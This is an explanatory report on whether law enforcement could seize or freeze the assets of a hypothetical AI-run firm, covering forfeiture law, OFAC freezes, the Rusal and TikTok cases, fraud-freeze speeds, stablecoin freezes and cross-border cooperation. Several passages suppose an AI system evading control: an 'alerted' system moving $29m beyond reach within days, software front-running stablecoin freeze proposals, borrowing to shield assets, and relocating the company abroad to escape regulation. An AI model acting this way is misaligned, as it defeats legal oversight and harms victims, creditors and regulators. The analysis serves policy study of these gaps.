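Tina Bennis and her husband owned an 11-year-old Pontiac that had cost them $600. Detroit police caught him in it with a prostitute, and Michigan took the car as a public nuisance, though Tina Bennis had known nothing about what he was doing. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution did not entitle her to keep her share or to be compensated for it. Most protection for innocent owners in the United States therefore comes from statutes, which legislatures can change.

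The main federal protection is the innocent-owner defence in section 983(d). An owner who learned of the offence must have done everything reasonable to stop it. Reporting it to the police and trying in good faith to withdraw the offender's permission to use the property both count. People who acquired their interest after the offence must instead prove that they gave something of value for it and had no reason to suspect a problem.

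It is not clear how a court would apply this to the example firm. The LLC owns the $12m, so the defence would depend on what the LLC knew. Courts normally treat a company as knowing what its employees and agents learn in their work. If a judge treated the AI system as an agent, its records of a fraud would defeat the defence. If not, the LLC might plead ignorance of everything its software had done, and owners would have a reason not to check. Judges can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would limit that tactic.

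The human member could strengthen the LLC's case by calling the police when he discovered the fraud and trying to cancel the system's access to the bank account. He would then have done roughly what the statute describes, even if he lacked the passwords to succeed.

Holding the money in his own name instead might leave him worse off. The statute's definition of an owner excludes "a nominee who exercises no dominion or control over the property". That wording describes a drug dealer's cousin who lends his name to a bank account, but also a person who opens an account for an AI system and leaves every decision to it.

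The *Bennis* majority did not decide whether the state may forfeit property that was stolen from its owner before being used in a crime. Mrs Bennis could not claim theft, because her husband co-owned the car and had her consent to use it. An owner who gives an AI system a budget has likewise consented to the use of that money, whatever the system does with it. Someone whose money a runaway system had stolen would have a much stronger constitutional argument against forfeiture.

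### Two freezes that judges condemned

Section 983 does not apply to seizures under IEEPA. If OFAC blocks someone's property, the owner has to rely on OFAC's own procedures and on the Constitution. The owner can ask OFAC in writing to reconsider, and can sue.

On 19 February 2006, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) froze the assets of KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, including about $1m in bank accounts, while investigating whether the charity supported the Palestinian group Hamas. Federal agents took its records and computers the same day. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Timothy Geithner, et al* (2009), the charity's lawyer challenged the freeze in writing that April, and OFAC did not acknowledge the letter for 13 months. It then provided 35 documents and a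 three-page summary of classified evidence, without explaining the specific charges. KindHearts guessed at the charges and sent back 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later claimed to have misplaced.

For more than two years OFAC also refused to let KindHearts pay lawyers from its blocked money. In 2008 OFAC began to allow up to $7,000 for each of two lawyers at each stage before an appeal. The charity sued that October with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

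Judge James Carr ruled in August 2009 that the freeze was an unlawful seizure. The ACLU describes this as the first ruling that the government needs a warrant based on probable cause to freeze an organisation's assets. Carr also found that OFAC had not given the charity adequate notice or a meaningful chance to respond. But he rejected broader claims, including the argument that OFAC's power was too vague to be constitutional, according to Justia's *Kindhearts For Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. vs. Paulsen. et al*.

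In May 2010 Carr ordered the government to show probable cause and explain the basis for the freeze, but the two sides settled before trial in January 2012. KindHearts had to dissolve despite its victory, while the government took it off its lists and paid $330,000 towards its legal costs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen*. Carr's decision does not bind other courts. A federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed with him about warrants in 2011, in a case about an Oregon charity, but courts elsewhere had held that a freeze is not a seizure.

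The leading European case is that of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council listed in October 2001 over suspected links to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his funds to implement the listing, and in 2005 a lower EU court held that it had almost no power to review the freeze. But the European Court of Justice's *The Court annuls the Council regulation* (2008) announced that EU courts can review such measures even when they implement a UN resolution.

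The EU court accepted that the Council could freeze funds without warning people beforehand, but held that it had to give Kadi the reasons afterwards and let him answer them. Because the Council had not done so, Kadi could not defend himself properly in court either, and the judges found the freeze an unjustified restriction of his property rights, according to Statewatch (2012). They left it in place for three months so that the Council could supply reasons, as Agence Europe's *Council must explain grounds for inclusions on list of persons and organisations* (2008) reports. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary and listed him again. The UN took him off its list in 2012, and the EU court ruled for him a second time in 2013.

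These rulings make a freeze easier to challenge but do little to delay one. KindHearts could not use its money freely for almost six years, and Kadi could not use his for eleven. The example firm would probably lose its customers within months, so a ruling in its favour would return the remaining money only after the business had failed. An AI system could write 1,369 pages of submissions in an afternoon, but nothing in the KindHearts record suggests that OFAC would reply any sooner.

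### Lenders, staff and customers

When the law acts against a firm with 10,000 customers, 10,000 people who did nothing wrong may lose something. The table shows how American law would usually treat people connected with the example firm, assuming the member could act for the LLC.

| Person | If the government seeks forfeiture | If OFAC freezes the firm |
|---|---|---|
| The LLC's member | Can defend the case for the LLC, but does not own its assets | Keeps his stake but can't take money out |
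| A lender with a recorded charge over the servers | Counts as an owner, up to the value of the debt | Needs a licence to collect |
| A contractor the firm has already paid | Keeps the payment if he gave value and had no reason to suspect an offence | Keeps the payment |
| An employee with unpaid wages | Has no claim to the seized property | Needs a licence to receive them |
| A customer who has paid in advance | Has no claim to the seized property | Needs a licence to get a refund |

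The lender has the strongest protection because section 983 counts mortgages, liens and recorded security interests as ownership, but not general unsecured claims. An AI system could exploit this by borrowing against everything the firm owned, which would give a genuine lender a reason to contest a seizure. However, the government could instead pursue the cash from the loan.

The government can reduce the harm to the others. The Justice Department can choose to return forfeited money to victims, and OFAC can license the payment of wages and refunds. In the earlier example the firm owes creditors $3m, so paying them in full would use only a quarter of its bank deposits.

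### Who could appear for a firm with no human in charge

The government could easily give a memberless LLC valid notice. Delaware requires every LLC to keep a registered agent in the state, usually a specialist company, which accepts legal papers and passes them on. The AI system would presumably read them within seconds.

Someone would then have to respond with a sworn claim, which software cannot make. If the operating agreement provided no human who could, the lender could appear, but only to protect the debt owed to it. A judge could appoint a custodian, but the custodian's job would be to preserve the property, not to argue that the firm should keep it. Judges occasionally ask an independent lawyer to argue a position that nobody else is defending, but rarely at trial.

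A default judgment would give the government everything except the lender's share, but courts can undo a default when the owner turns up. Sutton, one of the car owners in *Culley*, missed her case, lost by default and then persuaded the judge to reopen it. Someone whom the government failed to notify as required, and who did not learn of the seizure in time to contest it, also has up to five years to ask a court to set aside a forfeiture by an agency, though the government may then begin new forfeiture proceedings.

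A memberless firm could ask OFAC to reconsider a freeze more easily than it could appear in court, because the request starts with a letter. OFAC would probably want to know who had sent it. If the firm could name only its software, it would be confirming that software controlled it, which might have been one of the officials' original concerns.

### Aluminium and Oleg Deripaska

The strongest resistance to a freeze may come from people who have no legal claim. On 6 April 2018 OFAC sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and several companies he controlled, including Rusal, which made about 6% of the world's aluminium. Banks and traders stopped dealing with Rusal almost immediately, and its shares lost half their value on the next trading day in Hong Kong. Aluminium prices rose about 30% in two weeks, to more than $2,500 a tonne.

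European manufacturers and governments asked the US government for relief. Rusal owned a large refinery in Ireland that supplied smelters elsewhere in Europe, so a shortage there could have closed plants that had no Russian owner. On 23 April the Treasury gave customers until October, instead of June, to wind up their dealings with Rusal, and aluminium prices fell sharply. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said the target was Deripaska, not the people who depended on the company. OFAC kept extending the deadline until it removed Rusal from the sanctions list on 27 January 2019.

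Deripaska had to give up control in return. He cut his stake in Rusal's parent company, En+, from about 70% to below 45%, and could vote no more than 35% of its shares. He received no cash for the shares he gave up, and he himself stayed on the sanctions list. Critics objected that the deal relieved him of large debts, and that his former wife and a foundation he set up also held shares. The House of Representatives voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members voted the same way, three short of the number needed.

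Rusal's importance saved the company, but its owner still lost control of it. A similar deal for an AI-run firm would require its owners to replace the AI system, and OFAC would find that replacement harder to verify than a change in En+'s shareholders.

### TikTok's 170 million users

In 2024 Congress tried to force a change of control at TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, on national security grounds. Lawmakers feared that China could obtain Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. That March, as a House committee prepared to vote on the bill, TikTok showed its users a message urging them to call their representatives. Thousands did, overwhelming some offices. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. Several members said the campaign had shown them what worried them about the app.

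The law gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. After that date it barred app stores and hosting companies from serving the app, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January, and TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day. Donald Trump, who had promised to rescue the app, returned to office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed a single extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. Trump signed four more orders that year.

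Even so, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until 13 February, when they had assurances in writing from the attorney general. The app had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical penalty was $850bn. Companies that supply an AI-run firm might be just as cautious and stop serving it, even against the president's wishes.

In January 2026, a year after the deadline, ByteDance transferred TikTok's American business to a joint venture in which it kept 19.9%. Investors including the software company Oracle took control. The venture licenses the app's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and agreed to retrain it on American users' data. Users' attachment to the app helped delay and soften the law, and so did a popular president who wanted their support.

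### Whether dependence makes a firm harder to seize

Both cases partly support the idea that a firm becomes harder to seize as more people depend on it. Rusal got a reprieve within 17 days, and TikTok kept the same owner for a year after the law required a sale. An AI system could spend a great deal of money in a year. But in both cases the people who controlled the firm eventually had to give up much of that control.

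How quickly people can replace a firm matters more than how many depend on it. Millions of people can change email provider in a week, whereas a smelter designed around one refinery's product may need months to find another supplier. Customers also become less dependent once they have had a warning. EU members lobbied for Rusal in 2018, but in February 2025 the EU agreed to phase out imports of Russian aluminium.

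Governments have also taken control of firms because too many people depended on them. In September 2008 the US government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship, a form of receivership. Together they owned or guaranteed about $5tn of home loans, nearly half the American total. Congress had created the necessary power less than six weeks earlier. The government kept the companies running and took the right to buy 79.9% of their shares for almost nothing. Both were losing money and needed public support, so they were in no position to resist. A profitable AI-run firm would be better able to resist, but the case shows that a frightened legislature can quickly create the legal power to take over a firm.

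A government can also pay for the disruption it causes. When the United States ordered small telephone companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, many could not afford replacements. Congress provided $1.9bn in 2020 and about $3bn more in 2024. Payments like these go to innocent customers, so they do not defeat the purpose of the action, whereas compensating the target under the Takings Clause would.

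Compensation works less well when the harm spreads beyond the firm's own customers. The rise in aluminium prices affected every buyer worldwide, including those who had never dealt with Rusal. At roughly 60m tonnes a year, an extra $500 a tonne would cost buyers $30bn a year if all of them paid it. No government offered to cover that, and easing the sanctions was cheaper.

If a government acted against an AI-run firm, the harm to its customers would depend largely on whether someone else could provide the same service. The government could keep Rusal's smelters and TikTok's servers working because people other than the targeted owner knew how to run them. When the Dutch authorities lacked control of Nexperia's Chinese plants, carmakers ran short of chips. If hospitals or payment companies depended on work that only the firm's AI system could do, removing the system would interrupt their services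 even if the government left the firm itself intact. The government might then have to keep the system running under supervision, or license its model to a competitor before acting.

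## How fast money can be frozen after a fraud is detected

A government that has a legal ground and is willing to use it must still act before the firm moves or spends the money. The best measurements of how quickly this can be done come from fraud cases, because banks and police handle thousands of stolen payments a year and record how much money they save.

In most cases, someone loses money, discovers the fraud and reports it. The police then ask the bank or token issuer that received the money to freeze it, and the bank or issuer does so. The thief can empty the account at any point before the freeze. A court decides later who gets the money.

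In a Wisconsin case, freezing the stolen money took almost no time once a court ordered it, but the order came about three months after the scammer first contacted the victim. ICIJ's *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, an investigation by a network of journalists, reports that a stranger texted a man around May 2025. She persuaded him to put part of his savings into USDC, the stablecoin issued by the American company Circle, and deposit it on a fake investment site. In August a county court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 stolen USDC, and the company did so immediately. The freeze worked because the thief had left the coins in one wallet. In December a judge told Circle to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no technical means of doing this, and prosecutors charged it with disobeying the court, which it denies.

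### Victims who do not know

In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not realised it, according to the *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). A bank cannot hold a payment that the customer still believes is legitimate, unless the bank itself becomes suspicious.

Some countries have set up national anti-scam centres to shorten the delay between a report and a hold on the money. Singapore's police opened one in 2019, where bank staff work beside officers and can act on a report without waiting for a formal letter. Since July 2025 the police can also stop a person's bank from making transfers, normally for up to 30 days, if they believe a fraudster has deceived that person and other attempts to persuade the person have failed. Few other powers can be used before the victim complains.

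### Wires, instant payments and cards

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, asks banks to freeze suspicious transfers. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the team sends the details of a transfer to a named contact at the receiving bank. In 2025 the team acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.16bn in attempted theft. Banks froze $679m of it, or 58%, including $172m in 326 international cases.

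The 58% success rate covers only the cases the team took on. Victims reported losing more than $2.9bn to call-centre fraud alone that year. The team accepts only cases that meet its criteria, so it probably saw many of the most recoverable ones.

Personal contacts seem to matter as much as speed. In August 2025 two homebuyers sent $449,000 to a thief who had impersonated their lawyers. They told their bank, but the real lawyers could not reach the receiving bank. When the FBI's team asked, that bank confirmed the full sum was still in the account and on hold. In another case, the team had an account frozen in March after a Missouri buyer sent it $1.3m. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6m to the same account in April, the receiving bank recognised the problem and warned the sender's bank, which recalled the money.

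The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) asks its foreign counterparts to stop fraudulent wires sent abroad. These requests are most likely to succeed if someone reports the fraud to law enforcement within 72 hours of the transfer, according to FinCEN (2026). The agency gives no success rates for earlier and later reports, so the 72-hour figure is advice rather than a measured cut-off. Between 20 January 2025 and April 2026 the programme stopped $268m, of which victims got back $157m (59%). The rest may still be in foreign proceedings.

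Instant payments leave less time to freeze stolen money. Money sent through FedNow in the United States or Faster Payments in Britain arrives within seconds, and the sender cannot simply cancel it. Britain has responded by letting banks delay a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. Since October 2024 it has also made banks refund most individual victims, up to £85,000, even if nobody recovers the money from the thief.

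Card payments can be reversed for much longer. An American credit-card holder has 60 days after the statement to dispute a charge, and the card issuer can take the money back from the merchant's bank. This refund does not freeze anything, but a firm that sells by card depends on a payment processor, which can withhold its receipts if disputes rise. If the example firm's customers paid by card, the processor could cut off its income without a court order.

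### The race to freeze a stablecoin

ICIJ reports that Tether often freezes tokens before any court is involved, whereas Circle waits for a legal order. A Milwaukee County detective told its journalists he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle refused a request or the order arrived too late.

Even Tether needs time to freeze funds, because several people have to approve each freeze. Anyone watching the blockchain can see the proposal before it takes effect. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) examined 8,310 freezes of Tether's token USDT between 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them, the targets moved a total of $215.5m before the freeze took effect. The median target that escaped made its first transfer 77 minutes after the proposal, and the fastest took three seconds. In June 2025 one moved $37.3m in under four minutes. The $215.5m is small beside the $5.7bn that BlockSec counts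 as frozen by July 2026, but software that watches for proposals would be well suited to moving funds in time.

BlockSec sells monitoring services and so has a reason to stress the danger, but academic researchers have found a similar weakness. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied freezes on the Ethereum blockchain up to August 2025 and found that at least 7.3% of frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. A freeze is an ordinary transaction, so it has to compete for its place with the target's own transfer, and the operators who assemble each batch of transactions can favour whoever pays them more. In some cases the transfer went through first even though the issuer had submitted its freeze earlier.

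*The Tether Freeze Regime*, by the data firm Bitquery, covers freezes up to August 2026 and measures the share of money that had left addresses by the time Tether froze them. For Ethereum addresses frozen within a week of first receiving money, the share was 41%. On Tron, the blockchain where Tether now makes most of its freezes, it was 72%. For addresses frozen after more than six months, the shares were 88% on Ethereum and 99% on Tron.

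Bitquery blames slow freezing for the outflows, but it measures the delay from when an address first receives money, not from when someone reports a fraud. A wallet in use for six months would have paid out most of its receipts even if its owner had never feared a freeze. The figures therefore overstate how much money was moved to avoid a freeze. Also, about $629m of the money that left the quickly frozen addresses went to others that Tether later froze.

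Data firms can also disagree about simpler facts, such as whether issuers have frozen sanctioned addresses. Range's *Onchain Enforcement* found that issuers had frozen only 32 of 88 stablecoin addresses on OFAC's sanctions list. Bitquery later checked 180 listed addresses and found that Tether had frozen all of them.

Fast freezes can also lock up the wrong people's money. Tether has unfrozen 1,303 addresses, only four of which Bitquery's databases had linked to crime. On Ethereum, the median wait for release was 386 days.

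### What the GENIUS Act adds

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) will require stablecoin issuers to obey lawful orders, which must come from a court or an authorised agency under federal law, name the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to appeal. An order under state law, like the one in Wisconsin, would probably not qualify. The act also bars American exchanges from offering a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and will comply with lawful orders. This gives Tether, which is based in El Salvador, a strong commercial reason to obey.

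The Treasury's draft rule would extend stablecoin issuers' duty to freeze to tokens that other people are trading among themselves, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. The OCC, the main federal bank regulator for issuers, finished its own rule in October 2026 but left sanctions to the Treasury's, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule* reports. The Treasury sent its rule for White House approval in November (Keely, 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*). The draft gives issuers 12 months to comply once it is final, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose AML/CFT Sanctions Framework for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. The detailed freezing rules may therefore not apply until about the end of 2027, nearly a year after the GENIUS Act takes effect.

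Even where there is a duty to freeze funds, their holder may move them first, and an issuer that can freeze them may not do so promptly. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* reports that wallets belonging to the Cambodian group Huione kept sending large sums in USDT while American authorities were cutting the group off from the banking system.

### Coins without an issuer

Ether, like bitcoin, has no issuer that can freeze it. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5bn, nearly all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit. Eleven days later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that the thieves had converted most of it to bitcoin and that other companies had frozen about 3%. Those companies could freeze coins only when the coins passed through a service that someone controlled.

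| Payment | Time to arrive | Who can stop it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire or other bank transfer | Hours to days | The receiving bank | 58% frozen in the FBI team's 2025 cases |
| Instant payment | Seconds | The sending bank beforehand, or the receiving bank if the money is still there | No comparable figure |
| Card | Approved in seconds, paid to the merchant days later | The card issuer, through a dispute | Usually a refund, not a freeze |
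| Stablecoin | Seconds to minutes | The token issuer | 59% still there on Ethereum, and 28% on Tron, when Tether froze within a week |
| Bitcoin or ether in self-custody | Minutes | Nobody, until the coins reach an exchange | About 3% in the Bybit theft after 11 days |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the FBI measures reported cases, Bitquery measures addresses that Tether chose, and Bybit is a single theft by unusually skilled hackers.

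### A firm that nobody complains about

Fraud victims have every reason to call the bank. The example firm's customers received the software they paid for, so nobody would report a loss to a bank or police hotline, however large the firm became. The FBI's 58% measures how well the system works after a complaint, and the firm might never cause one.

The bank holding the money could become suspicious on its own. American banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, normally within 30 days of detecting it, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. They may not tell the customer, and in urgent cases they must also telephone the police. But the report does not freeze the account. Banks also look for signs of crime, and honest sales followed by large purchases of computing capacity might not look criminal.

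The comparison with fraud is also too pessimistic in some respects. A fraudster uses an account to pass money on and can then abandon it, whereas the example firm has servers in a known building, contractors who expect payment and customers who know its website. If it turned all its cash into bitcoin, many of its suppliers would refuse to be paid in it. A sudden transfer of that size might also alert the bank and, if anyone had a legal claim that let them ask for a freezing order, help persuade a judge that the assets were about to disappear.

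### The example firm from hour 1 to day 60

Suppose a bank analyst first suspects the example firm at noon on a Monday, and the firm earns nothing after that. The table tracks the $29m in bank deposits, stablecoins and cloud credits that an American freeze could stop. It leaves out the bitcoin, the servers and the contractors.

The unaware firm in the table keeps spending its deposits at the usual $6m a month. The alerted firm's AI system learns of the suspicion at once and tries to put all the firm's assets beyond reach. We assume that the system can swap the stablecoins for bitcoin within an hour, and that the firm's bank lets it send out $2m a day without telephoning the human member. It uses this money to buy bitcoin or pay foreign suppliers in advance. It also uses up the firm's cloud credits at the rate assumed earlier, about $0.7m a day.

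| Time since the first suspicion | Unaware firm has spent | A freeze would still stop | Alerted firm has moved or spent | A freeze would still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | $8,000 | $29m | $10m | $19m |
| Day 3 | $0.6m | $28.4m | $16.2m | $12.8m |
| Day 60 | $12m | $17m | $29m | Nothing |

The alerted firm would empty its bank account on day 6 and use its last credits on day 13. A freeze within FinCEN's 72 hours would therefore save less than half of the $29m. Nothing would be left to freeze by day 60, the bank's deadline for reporting a customer when it has no suspect. An OFAC investigation would take months longer, and the forfeiture deadlines start only after a seizure.

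Officials have much longer to act against the unaware firm. They could take a month to build a case and lose only $6m, although the firm would have bought something with that money.

How much a freeze saves the alerted firm depends heavily on the bank. If the bank had to call the member before letting more than $200,000 leave in a day, the software would need 60 days to empty the account, no faster than the firm's ordinary spending. A freeze on day 3 would then stop $18.2m instead of $12.8m. The bank and the member would have to agree on that limit before anyone was suspicious, and the member would have to refuse the transfer when the bank called. No similar limit protects the stablecoins unless the firm keeps them with a custodian that has to approve each transfer.

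## Freezing assets across borders

An AI system that expects a freeze has a reason to send money abroad, and the example firm's $5m of servers are already there. An American judge can punish people in the United States who disobey an order, but cannot send marshals into another country to close an account or unplug a machine. A freeze works abroad only if a foreign authority adopts it or a company that does business in both countries obeys it. Tether can block its tokens wherever the holder lives, and Microsoft cut off a refinery in India because of European sanctions. A foreign bank or data centre with no American business has no such reason to comply.

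### Asking another state for help

The formal way to get a foreign freeze is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather evidence or secure property for a criminal case. Suppose American prosecutors believe the example firm bought its servers with the proceeds of fraud. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025), from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, describes roughly these steps:

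1. Investigators contact their foreign counterparts informally to find out which machines belong to the firm and whether they are still in the building.
2. Prosecutors get an order from an American court, if the foreign state requires one. Some states will act on the request alone.
3. The Justice Department sends the request to its counterpart. It cites the treaty, sets out the facts, links the servers to the fraud and mentions any deadline.
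4. The foreign authority accepts the request, accepts part of it, asks for more information or refuses.
5. A foreign court or prosecutor enforces the American order or issues a local one.
6. The owner, and anyone else with an interest in the servers, can object.

According to FATF, confiscation requests made without preparation are the least likely to succeed. Prosecutors who win a forfeiture order at home must ask the foreign state to enforce it, as they did with the freeze. Complicated cases typically involve dozens of supplementary requests.

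Most states will not freeze property for another state unless the conduct would also be an offence under their own law, a requirement called dual criminality. The two offences do not need the same name, so fraud rarely causes difficulty. Moving clients' money without a licence might cause difficulty if the foreign state would not have required one. The rule would also weaken any new law aimed at AI-run firms. If Congress made it a crime for such a firm to operate without registering, a state with no similar law could refuse to freeze its property, even if the breach were clear.

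### How long it takes and how much comes back

Nobody appears to publish a worldwide average response time for freezing requests. The figures usually cited are old and mostly concern requests for electronic evidence. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the American government's average response time at about ten months, and in 2014 a Council of Europe committee reported that six to 24 months was normal. The law firm White & Case, in *Interpol's first Silver Notice*, calls the process "notoriously slow and often fruitless". At its usual rate, the example firm would spend $60m in ten months, if its income kept up.

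Requests for help from another country can succeed. FATF reports that after the United States asked for help with a drug and money-laundering case, Indian investigators searched the suspects' premises, seized 268 bitcoin and attached property worth $1.1m. The suspects were people in India, so the police could search them, but an AI system's copy of a key might be on a machine in a third country.

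Estimates of how much criminal money states recover are low everywhere. *Igniting Global Asset Recovery*, from the British security think tank RUSI, calls the often-cited figure of less than 1% outdated. In 2016 Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that member states had frozen or seized 2.2% of criminal proceeds and eventually confiscated 1.1%. All such percentages are uncertain because total criminal proceeds can only be roughly estimated. FATF (2025) reports that more than 80% of the jurisdictions it has assessed have low or moderate effectiveness in asset recovery. A lawful firm's money would be easier to trace, but a request to freeze it abroad would go through the same offices that handle criminal assets.

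### Faster channels

Countries have set up faster ways to cooperate before a formal request is made. Each has a financial intelligence unit, an office that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Under standards that FATF revised in 2023, the unit or another authority must be able to suspend a suspicious payment, including when a foreign counterpart asks. The authority needs reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing, and it may decline a foreign request.

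Countries allow suspensions of anywhere from one banking day to an indefinite period, though most in a 2022 survey allowed between two and 30 days. If the requesting state has not obtained a longer-lasting order before the suspension ends, the bank can release the money. A longer suspension gives the state more time to obtain that order but is more likely to alert the customer.

In May 2023 an Italian public body paid €1.036m to a Hungarian company after fraudsters diverted an invoice. The company began transferring the money elsewhere the same day, but Hungary's intelligence unit and the banks stopped about €1.034m. The two countries' units exchanged information, and the Budapest police then obtained a seizure order.

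INTERPOL, which links the police forces of 196 countries, runs a similar channel called Global Rapid Intervention of Payments (I-GRIP). A commodity firm in Singapore sent $42.3m to a false supplier's account in Timor-Leste on 19 July 2024 and discovered the fraud four days later, according to INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam*. Singapore's police used I-GRIP to ask for help. On 24 July they learned that $39m had been frozen, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International cooperation leading to the biggest recovery* (2024), and arrests led to the recovery of another $2m.

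The thieves had left more than 90% of the money in one account for several days. Software that expected a freeze would probably have moved it within minutes. I-GRIP also depends on the receiving country, because INTERPOL cannot freeze an account itself. In this case Timor-Leste's financial intelligence unit froze the account, according to *Record breaking recovery* by the Egmont Group, the international network of such units.

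INTERPOL's Silver Notice, a pilot that began in January 2025, asks police in other countries to trace property. The pilot has 81 participating countries and more than 200 active requests, which seek $2.2bn in assets (INTERPOL, *Silver Notice*). Police have traced just over $40m, less than 2% of that sum, although many of the requests are recent. Once property is traced, the countries involved must arrange any freeze between themselves. Switzerland, an important banking centre, had not joined by late 2025, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *INTERPOL Silver Notices*.

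The EU has gone furthest in requiring states to enforce each other's freezing orders. Under Regulation 2018/1805, which has applied since December 2020, a member state must normally recognise another's criminal freezing order as if its own court had made it. If the issuing state shows that the freeze is urgent, the receiving state has 48 hours to decide whether to recognise the order and another 48 hours to carry it out. For 32 categories of serious crime, including fraud and money laundering, the receiving state cannot check whether the conduct is also a crime under its own law, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years in the issuing state. Denmark and Ireland do not take part.

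| Channel | What it does | What it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by an intelligence unit | Stops a payment, usually for days or weeks | Suspicion of a crime | Does not cover machines or software |
| I-GRIP | Sends an urgent request to stop a payment | A suspected crime and a willing recipient | The money may have moved on |
| Silver Notice | Helps police trace property | A criminal investigation | Freezes nothing |
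| EU freezing order | Freezes property of any kind, within four days if urgent | Criminal proceedings in a member state | Does not serve countries outside the system |

Only the EU order could cover the example firm's servers. An American prosecutor could not use that order and would have to send an ordinary request, even for servers in Germany.

In 2023, FATF revised its standards to extend some of this speed to the rest of the world. Countries must now be able to enforce foreign freezing and confiscation orders without starting an investigation of their own, and to confiscate some criminal property without a conviction. They may still refuse particular requests. FATF cannot fine them, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and foreign banks treat customers there with more suspicion.

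### A state that does not act

A freeze may not stop a business if its host state will not cooperate. In April 2022, OFAC sanctioned the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex for handling money from ransomware groups and online drug markets. Garantex operated mostly from Moscow, where American sanctions have no force, and it stayed open for almost three more years.

In March 2025 German and Finnish police seized Garantex's servers, and American authorities froze more than $26m in cryptocurrency. Garantex stopped trading, but according to the US Treasury its managers had already prepared a successor, Grinex, and moved customers' deposits there. Grinex, registered in Kyrgyzstan, handled billions of dollars in transactions within months. The Treasury sanctioned it that August.

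The police were able to shut down the exchange's computers because the machines were in Germany and Finland, but they did not get the deposits that its managers had moved, or the managers in Moscow. An AI-run firm could also choose a host that ignores American orders. If the example firm moved to escape the police, though, its customers could stop buying its software more easily than Garantex's customers could leave, because Garantex's customers mostly wanted to trade in roubles and had few alternatives.

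### Pressure through the dollar

A government can also threaten the businesses that serve a firm abroad. When two foreign banks settle a payment in dollars, the money usually passes between their accounts at banks in New York, which gives American authorities jurisdiction. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and agreed to pay almost $9bn.

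Secondary sanctions go further by penalising foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party, even if no American takes part. In December 2023 President Biden authorised the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system for supporting Russia's military industry. Within weeks, banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying or refusing Russian payments, although the Treasury had not yet penalised any bank under the new power.

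The threat is much weaker against a bank that does little business in dollars. The Treasury cut off China's Bank of Kunlun in 2012 because it served Iranian banks, but it remained a main channel for trade between China and Iran for years afterwards. Governments can also tell their companies not to comply. An EU regulation from 1996 forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, though many have obeyed them anyway to protect their American business.

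Data-centre operators are vulnerable to similar pressure if they have American customers or need licences to buy American chips. But secondary sanctions need a legal basis, normally an order under IEEPA that covers the target's conduct. Without that basis, a government can ask operators to drop the firm but cannot lawfully penalise them for refusing.

### Changing a company's nationality

LoPucki argues that an AI system could escape regulation by moving the company it controls to another country. The company could sell its assets to a new company there, merge into a foreign company, or convert into one. A foreign company can also register in Delaware or Nevada while continuing to exist at home, and later give up either registration. LoPucki suggests that an AI system could keep such a second registration ready in case one country turned hostile.

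In a 2018 survey of eight jurisdictions, six let companies both enter and leave by at least one method, while China and Japan allowed none. Some of the rules have since changed. Britain has left the EU system that covered its cross-border mergers. An EU directive now covers conversions between member states, but officials have up to three months, or longer in suspicious cases, to check whether a company is moving for an abusive purpose.

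Registering in another country changes which country's law decides who may run the company and what it must disclose, so it would defeat a state law against AI managers. It would do much less against a freeze. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever assets remain in its territory. If the example firm became a Cayman Islands company, its $12m would still be in the same American bank, its cloud credits would still be with an American provider, and its customers would still pay from the same places. It would normally still owe its debts.

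Moving a company offshore might make its assets easier to freeze. IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign person or country has an interest, which protects most of what an American-owned Delaware firm owns. A Cayman company is foreign, so none of its property would have that protection.

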